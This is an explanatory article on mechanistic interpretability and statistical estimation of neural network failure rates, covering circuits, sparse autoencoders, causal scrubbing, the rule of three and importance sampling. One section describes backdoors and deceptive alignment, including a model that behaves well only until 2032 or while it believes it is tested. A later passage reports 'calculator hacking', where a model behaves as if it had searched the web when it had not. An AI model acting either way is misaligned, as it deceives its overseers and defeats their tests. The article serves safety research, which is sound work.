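# Mechanistic explanation and statistical estimation of neural network behaviour: what counts as understanding a model

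## What there is to explain about a trained network

Mechanistic explanation and statistical estimation are two ways to find out what a neural network does. A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. The largest, such as the language models behind chatbots, contain far more numbers than anyone could read. Statistical estimation involves running the network on a sample of inputs and generalising to other inputs. Mechanistic explanation involves working out how the network's internal structure produces its outputs. Most people who work on either want to know in advance when a model will fail. They disagree about what would count as understanding a model: an account that a person can follow, an accurate number with a known margin of error, a proof, or any tool that helps engineers build safer systems.

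### Weights, layers and training

A network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations, which change with the input, while the weights stay the same once training ends. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest design, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. An MLP with two hidden layers computes M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x)), where x is the input, each W is a table of weights and φ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). They alternate MLP layers with attention layers, in which the computation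 at one position uses activations at earlier positions. Their output is a score for every possible next token.

Training starts with random weights, measures the network's error on a batch of examples, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions the network performs well. The developer chooses the layers, the data and the loss, but not the method by which the network gets from input to output, and training does not produce a description of that method. In ordinary software, a programmer writes readable source code and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. A trained network resembles machine instructions with no source code. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this comparison through the early literature on reverse-engineering networks.

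In one sense the weights are already a full description of the network, since anyone who has them can compute the output for any input. But nobody can tell from the weights what the output will be, or why, without doing the computation. Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to explain networks mathematically, gives a current example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). We can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, solves randomly generated mathematics problems by testing it on them, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

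### The failure rate

Write M for the model and M(x) for its output on an input x. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant: x is a description of a project, M(x) is the action that the assistant suggests, and its owners want it never to suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm. Two more ingredients turn that wish into a quantity. The input distribution D gives the probability with which the model meets each input. The failure detector C examines an output and returns 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is then

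E[C(M(x))], where x comes from D.

E stands for expected value, the average over all inputs, each weighted by its probability. Because C takes only the values 0 and 1, this average equals the probability that an input from D leads to a failure. If M fails on two in every thousand inputs from D, the failure rate is 0.002. Language models usually pick their outputs partly at random, but this changes little because the random choices can be counted as part of the input, as Jacob Hilton of ARC (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation*.

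Someone has to choose both C and D, because neither is part of the model. ARC's default proposal for C is a trusted, weaker AI system that gets extra time to examine each action M suggests and may question M about it. This detector might be unable to recognise a harmful action suggested by a much more capable M, and it might flag some harmless actions. D can have a simple formula, as with strings of independent random words, or it can be the actual stream of customers' requests, which nobody can write down. It can also be the working method of a red team, a group that tries to provoke failures, since any procedure that turns random choices into inputs defines a distribution. A failure rate therefore depends on C and D as well as on M.

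### Average, rare, worst-case and shifted behaviour

A very small network helps to separate four questions that people ask about a model's behaviour. The network, an example from *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), takes a single number x, subtracts 10 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs max(x − 10, 0). Let D be the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any output above zero counts as a failure.

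Average behaviour is what the model does across D as a whole, such as its accuracy or its mean output. The small network's mean output is zero to more than twenty decimal places. Training optimises average behaviour, since the loss is an average over examples. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) observes that current alignment techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are good at improving the average case on the training distribution but give no good guarantee about the worst case.

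Rare behaviour is what the model does on a tiny fraction of D. The small network fails only when x exceeds 10, which happens with a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. A computer that tried a billion random inputs every second would need about four million years, on average, to find one failure. More generally, as Wu notes, we learn almost nothing from testing n random inputs about behaviour with a probability well below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls the task of estimating the probability of such behaviour low probability estimation. These probabilities matter when a model is used heavily. A model that fails once in a billion queries and answers ten billion queries a day will fail about ten times a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) also starts from the observation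 that even rare failures will occur at billions of queries a day.

Worst-case behaviour concerns whether any failing input exists, however improbable it is under D. The small network fails on x = 11, so anyone who can choose the input can make it fail every time. An attacker can choose the input, and searches for a prompt that works. A model with no failing input has a failure rate of zero under every possible D, so a worst-case guarantee would also settle the other questions about failure. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to establish that guarantee by checking them one at a time.

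Shifted behaviour is what the model does when D changes. If the centre of the bell curve moves to 10, the small network fails on half of its inputs, though no weight has changed. Wu and Hilton's main reason for studying rare failures is that a kind of input that hardly ever occurs in testing can become common in use. An accurate failure rate for the old D does not provide one for the new D. ARC concedes, about its own proposals, that an estimate for a fixed distribution might give people very little information about how often a system will fail in practice.

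### Induction and deduction

People can reason about these questions from observed cases or from structure. Wu informally defines inductive reasoning as extending a property of observed cases to similar cases, and deductive reasoning as inferring a thing's other properties from its structure. Deductive reasoning in this sense need not amount to a proof. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has support of both kinds. Mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which is inductive evidence that it holds for larger numbers. The deductive argument starts from how densely the primes occur. A large even number splits into so many pairs that, at that density, it would be astonishing if no pair consisted of two primes. This argument falls short of a proof because it treats the primes as if they fell at random.

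Estimating a failure rate from random test inputs is induction. Random draws are very likely to be representative, whatever goes on inside the network, and Wu grants that inductive arguments are often more convincing than deductive ones, especially where such guarantees exist. Reading the small network's failure rate off its formula is deduction. This took one line and covered an event that no sample of practical size would contain, but the formula had only one step, while a real network has a great many.

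ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which inductive and deductive estimates of a network's average output differ widely. The network takes a string of n bits, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. When tested on a hundred inputs, it outputs 1 every time. An inductive estimate of the average is then 1. A purely deductive estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, which is below 10⁻²⁸ for strings of 100 bits. It counts the hundred ones but keeps the original 0 for every other input, because nothing in the analysis connects the tested inputs to the rest.

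That answer is absurd as a prediction of the next output. ARC's defence is that if the network always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why it does, and the estimator should move to 1 only when given that explanation. This defence depends on the conjecture that such explanations exist. A method can also be inductive without using chance. Wu counts it as induction even when a tester picks the hundred inputs by a fixed rule and generalises from them.

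### Backdoors and deceptive alignment

Some failures leave almost no trace in ordinary tests. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines a backdoor as a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger, but much as before on ordinary inputs. The trigger might be an odd phrase known only to the person who planted it. Deceptive alignment is a similar possibility, but it would arise from ordinary training, without an adversary. A deceptively aligned model behaves well only while it believes that it is being tested or trained, so the trigger is any clue that it is not. ARC takes the term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where it describes a system that reasons about its training objective and performs well on it until there are clues that it has left the training environment.

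Hilton offers a deliberately simple case. A model infers the current year from every input, behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, and then does something completely different. Its average behaviour in today's tests is excellent and its failure rate on today's documents is close to zero, but inputs that make it fail exist and will arrive in time. To catch the problem by running the model, testers must write documents that convincingly appear to come from 2032, and an intelligent system may notice inconsistencies in them. Someone who could read the model's internals might find the branch that checks the year and remove it. Hilton presents this as a hope, and the branches in real networks are not labelled.

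### Five views, and two meanings of "mechanistic"

Researchers hold at least five views of what it would take to understand a model. On the circuit view, understanding a behaviour means describing it as a small set of parts and connections that a person can read and test by intervening on the model. Advocates of sampling want an estimate of the model's behaviour, with error bars, based on randomly drawn inputs. Proponents of heuristic arguments would deduce the estimate from the weights, using default assumptions, such as independence, that further argument can correct. A stricter standard is a formal proof of a bound on the model's performance that is much shorter than a check of every input. Pragmatists judge any method by whether it helps people predict, repair or control models. The views overlap in practice. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*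 describes the group's research as an attempt to combine reverse-engineering networks with formal verification, using mathematical explanations where others use natural language.

Circuit researchers and ARC use the word "mechanistic" differently, which causes confusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. In its narrow technical sense, the term means research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise describe the field as understanding networks through causal explanations. Saphra and Wiegreffe also find the term used more loosely, both for any study of a model's internals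 and for whatever a particular research community produces.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic when it follows deductively from the network's structure, but acknowledges in *Competing with sampling* that it has no formal definition of the term. For example, the estimator in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* derives properties of the network's behaviour directly from the weights, without ever running the model. This doesn't require a person to understand anything. ARC expects that the explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and intends it to be used by an algorithm.

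Work can be mechanistic in one sense but not the other. A researcher who finds a circuit by switching off parts of a model on a few hundred sample inputs has a causal explanation, but it generalises from samples, which ARC's usage rules out. An algorithm that computes a single accurate failure rate from a billion weights fits ARC's usage but doesn't produce an explanation that a person can read. "Circuit explanation" is a clearer name for an account that a person can read, and "mechanistic estimate" for a number deduced from the weights.

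## Explanation by circuits that a person can read and test

Circuit researchers expect anyone who understands a behaviour to be able to predict the effect of changing the parts that produce it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. In the paper's account, reverse-engineering involves splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does and testing the descriptions.

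The parts of a circuit are usually features or neurons (single units of an MLP layer). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this text is about Texas". In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described early examples of circuits in the image classifier InceptionV1.

Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the running model. Ablation removes a part's activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the activation that the same part has on a different input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Let m be the model's preference for the right answer, for example the score it gives "are" minus the score it gives "is" after the words "The parents". Then

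faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(whole model) − m(everything ablated)],

where each m is an average over a set of test sentences. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also ablate the circuit and keep the rest, which should bring the same fraction close to 0. They call this second score completeness.

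### A complete case: modular addition

The best-known full explanation concerns a very small transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained networks to add two whole numbers, a and b, modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by p, as a clock does with hours. For example, if p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the answer is 2, because 9 is 7 + 2. They found that the networks add by rotating around a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls this the trigonometric algorithm.

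1. Each number becomes an angle. A seventh of a turn is 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4.
2. The middle layers combine the two pairs using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is (−0.22, 0.97), which is the angle 102.9°, or two sevenths of a turn.
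3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score equal to the cosine of the difference between this angle and the angle for c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.

The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds the scores. At frequency k, the number n becomes the angle 2πkn/p, so the full score for c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies it uses.

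| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 1 and k = 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the gap between the correct answer's score and the next-highest score from 0.38 to 1.60. With p = 113, a typical size in these experiments, a single frequency would give a gap of only 0.0015.

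Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by analysing the weights and activations and by ablating individual frequencies. Their explanation also accounted for grokking, in which these networks memorise their training examples early and then, much later, abruptly begin to answer new examples correctly. Measurements based on the algorithm showed that the networks changed steadily throughout training, in phases of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the parts responsible for the correct method appear before the sudden improvement on test examples. Someone who looked only at test results would therefore have missed them.

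Whether a mechanism looks simple can depend on how researchers describe it. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier method than the one addition networks use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to a frequency analysis that suits addition. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹, which leaves the remainder 6. When the analysis uses such exponents, it finds a few clean frequencies in the multiplication network and the same rotation algorithm as in addition networks.

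### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers knew exactly what the modular addition network was supposed to compute, but a language model performs many tasks, and many of its neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, which is called polysemanticity. Anthropic (2022) studied one explanation, superposition, in small artificial networks. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The post adds that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

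Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose a network represents three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120° apart. When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can read off any feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding up the products. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, which a ReLU turns into 0. But when the first two features occur together, each gives only 0.5. The scheme therefore works if features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one input, although neither neuron represents a single feature.

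A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions from the first network's activations. Its encoder computes a list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where x is the list of activations and W, b and c are learned. Usually f is many times longer than x. A decoder then rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few nonzero strengths. In the two-neuron example, an ideal autoencoder would turn (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0). Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

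A transcoder has a similar design but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the layer and trace how features at one stage produce features at the next.

### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They compare their tools to a microscope. They aim to look first, with few assumptions, because training may produce mechanisms that nobody would think to test for.

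The researchers first trained a transcoder with 30 million features to replace the model's MLP neurons. The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they added error nodes, which make up the difference from the original model and which nobody can interpret. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, meaning how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one, and treated them as fixed. From this they computed an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each active feature influenced other features and the output on that prompt. Finally, they removed the weak connections, then grouped related features by hand.

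In one example, the model outputs "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested the two-step path on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that promote naming a capital barely changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

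When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. Suppressing them led the model to write a different second line, ending in "habit". The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

When researchers test a circuit by intervening on it, changes in the model's actual output are the strongest evidence. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method of intervening holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the graph and the model are partly guaranteed to agree before that layer. They got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes.

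### Harm pressure: tracing wrong answers to one feature

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and colleagues use features to explain a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they put a statement of harmful intent before each question. They considered three explanations for the drop.

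One hypothesis was that the harmful context changes which option the model represents as correct. The evidence was against this, because a "correct answer" feature remained stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases. Another hypothesis was that the model selects the right option and then reverses its choice at a late stage. Selection happens in attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, each of which copies information from certain earlier positions. Under harm pressure, the relevant heads were often already copying from the wrong option, which ruled out a late reversal.

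The remaining explanation was that something was interfering with these heads. The researchers identified a feature that is normally active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, this feature combines with "harm detection" features to reduce attention to the text where harm detection is active. Right and wrong options then receive similar attention, which fits an accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Subtracting this one feature from the activations, a technique called steering, restored accuracy to 93%.

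The repair is good evidence that the feature plays a causal role, although the researchers report it on the same questions that led them to the feature. If harm detection on the right option causes the problem, suppressing it there should help, but it did not help consistently. Strengthening harm detection on the wrong option did restore accuracy to 81%. The researchers also have not worked out how the error components interact with the refusal feature. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

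### Sparse networks and the return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders introduce errors, so a circuit built from their features may partly reflect the tool. One response is to train networks that are easier to interpret in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

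One task is to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. Ablating the few nodes in a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that single weights in such models often have a meaning that researchers can state, far more often than in ordinary models.

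Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the leading models. The researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, using learned mappings to translate between the two models' activations, but those results are preliminary.

In 2026 Arora and colleagues at Transluce, a research laboratory, argued that ordinary neurons had been readable all along. They pointed out that earlier comparisons had usually examined an MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. Measuring the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of finding the important neurons, around 200 were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. This matched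 the best results from sparse autoencoders without adding a second network and its errors. The test covered four sentence templates, with 40 held-out examples for each.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, goes further and argues that researchers, himself included, misread the original evidence for superposition. A famous InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars turns out to respond to a V shape they share. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's strongly positive or strongly negative activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

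A follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test compared activating passages with random text, which is easier to tell apart from them than similar passages are. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted activations guessed from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage, but only where the neuron fires strongly.

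These results mostly concern what individual neurons respond to, and accurate labels for neurons do not explain how thousands of them together produce an answer. Critics have also questioned the wider conclusion. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

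### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Ablation can show that a part matters, but not that it carries the information attributed to it. Two stricter tests swap activations between inputs.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of a network's behaviour by making changes that should have no effect under that explanation. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of a simple computation and matches each step to a part of the network. Working backwards from the output, the test replaces each part's activation with the one from another input, chosen at random from those that match the original on the information the part is supposed to carry. Parts treated as irrelevant receive activations from unrelated inputs. If the explanation is correct, the network's average performance should stay the same.

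Suppose someone claims that one part of the modulo-7 network carries only the remainder when a + b is divided by 7. When the network runs on (5, 4), the test may swap in that part's activation from (3, 6), because both sums leave a remainder of 2. If the claim is right, the network should still answer 2. If the part also carried the value of a, and later layers used it, swaps like this would cause mistakes and lower average performance.

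Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021, defines when a simple algorithm is a correct simplified description of a complicated system. Its main test includes swaps that should change the answer. For example, the researcher runs the network on (5, 4) but swaps in the supposed remainder from (1, 2). The simple algorithm outputs 3 after the same swap, so the network should too. The score is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The exchange of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows the same logic, though on only a few prompts.

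An explanation passes either test if the network behaves as it predicts across the inputs and swaps that the researchers tried. A pass is stronger evidence when the explanation is more specific. An explanation that claims only that every detail of the network matters allows no swaps, so it passes causal scrubbing without explaining anything. A pass also does not rule out other explanations that would fit. Few explanations of large models have met even this standard. Gao and colleagues relied on average-value ablation, and they acknowledge that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

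### Predictions about inputs nobody has tried

The strongest argument for circuit explanations is that knowing the correct mechanism can let a person predict behaviour on inputs unlike any in the test set. For example, one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models must close a Python list with either one bracket or two. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

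The model averages opening brackets over the tokens instead of counting them, so its signal weakens as a list gets longer. In an invented example, a nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, a simple list with 1 has 0.1, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, below the threshold. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list twice. Both predictions were correct. The long-list failure also occurred in the complete, unablated sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Ordinary test scripts might have contained a few such failures, but a tester would have had no particular reason to look for them.

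Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which two features in a language model both seemed to represent "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass, but suppressing the other did not. This second feature had outgoing connections to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The researchers predicted that it would matter when the model was asked for green's code, and suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. Tigges and colleagues likewise used their descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

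The same update from Anthropic shows that the usual labels are a poor guide to what features cause. Researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change a given answer when suppressed. The model scored 0.457 when given the texts that activate each feature most, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5. Its score improved only to 0.355 when the researchers added the words that each feature promotes and its connections to later features.

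Circuit researchers acknowledge that their explanations are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that a model's computation is enormously complex even for simple prompts, and that their diagrams leave most of it out. They see a very significant chance that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing wrong would be only slight evidence that a model is safe. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviours to be so large that people may need automated help to understand them. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

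## Estimation from samples of the model's behaviour

Testing a model on randomly drawn inputs gives an estimate of its failure rate, with a known error, even if the model's computation has no simple description. This is the main attraction of the black-box view, which considers only a model's inputs and outputs. A dangerous answer does the same harm whatever circuit produced it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, propose a test of understanding that fits this view, based on whether developers can predict how a model will behave before they release it.

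### Sampling error and the rule of three

Suppose a tester draws N inputs independently from D, runs the model on each and counts k failures. The estimate k/N is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true failure rate p. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

If the true failure rate p is 0.002 and the number of runs N is 10,000, the tester should expect about 20 failures and a standard error of about 0.00045. About 95% of such samples give an estimate within two standard errors of p, here between 0.0011 and 0.0029. The standard error depends on p and N, not on the number of weights in the model. It shrinks as one over the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

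Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes many runs because the standard error must be small compared with the rate. A tester needs to see about 100 failures to get the standard error down to a tenth of the rate. If the model fails on average once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs.

Testers often see no failures, which gives an estimate of zero even though the true rate may be higher. If the failure rate were p, the chance of N clean runs would be (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is very close to 3/N. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Other confidence levels use a different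 constant. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 clean runs are enough to bound a failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change someone's mind. The calculation uses a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and compares two hypotheses about a model, one with twice the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is almost 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a benchmark of this size provides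 almost no evidence about such rare failures.

A reported rate of 0% doesn't establish an upper bound on the true rate unless the tester also states the number of runs and how they were chosen. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers reporting such results counted different things. One OpenAI figure counted repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each.

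### Error bars on evaluations

The same arithmetic applies to scores on tests of ability, which developers have usually published without error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and reporting a standard error beside every score. If a model answers 65.5% of 5,000 questions correctly, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus about 1.3 points.

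This formula assumes that the questions are independent. In reading-comprehension tests they are not, because several questions are about the same passage. On one such test, DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 without this adjustment. The rule of three also assumes independent trials, so 10,000 rewordings of one prompt can't be counted as 10,000 trials. To compare two models, Miller advises giving both the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each question, which removes much of the noise from differences in question difficulty.

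### Samples from real use

Estimating a model's behaviour on a distribution D requires inputs from D, and a test suite full of deliberately difficult prompts comes from a different distribution. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI start from real conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the frequency of each kind is used as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts.

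They made 60 such forecasts for three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and fixed those for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

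For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast did nearly as well as the simulation. It assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories. The researchers found no overall advantage for the simulation on the measure they had chosen in advance, though it did better in the categories that changed most. The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

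OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated deployment as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming. The rule of three still applies to this method. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Two families of methods can estimate rarer failures without any theory of the model's internals.

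### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws likely failures more often than they really occur and then corrects for having done so. The tester chooses a second distribution, Q, that favours inputs on which the model may fail. Each failure counts in proportion to how much more or less common its input is under D than under Q:

failure rate = the average of C(M(x)) × D(x)/Q(x), where x comes from Q.

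Suppose one kind of input always makes a model fail and has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under D. A tester who knows roughly what to look for picks a Q that produces this kind of input half the time. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 runs there will be about 250 failures, with a total weight of about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would probably find no failures in 500 runs, and would need about five million runs to be equally accurate.

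The method depends on Q covering every kind of failure. If a second kind of failing input is equally common under D, but Q produces it only once in a million draws, a sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will then be half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will show that it is wrong. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because the occasional sample that does include this input gives an estimate above 20%.

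Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the random choices a language model makes while writing an answer. They first show that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. To estimate small probabilities of harmful answers with fewer samples, they make an unsafe version of the model by steering its activations towards harmful answers. They sample from this version and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities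 of around 1 in 10,000.

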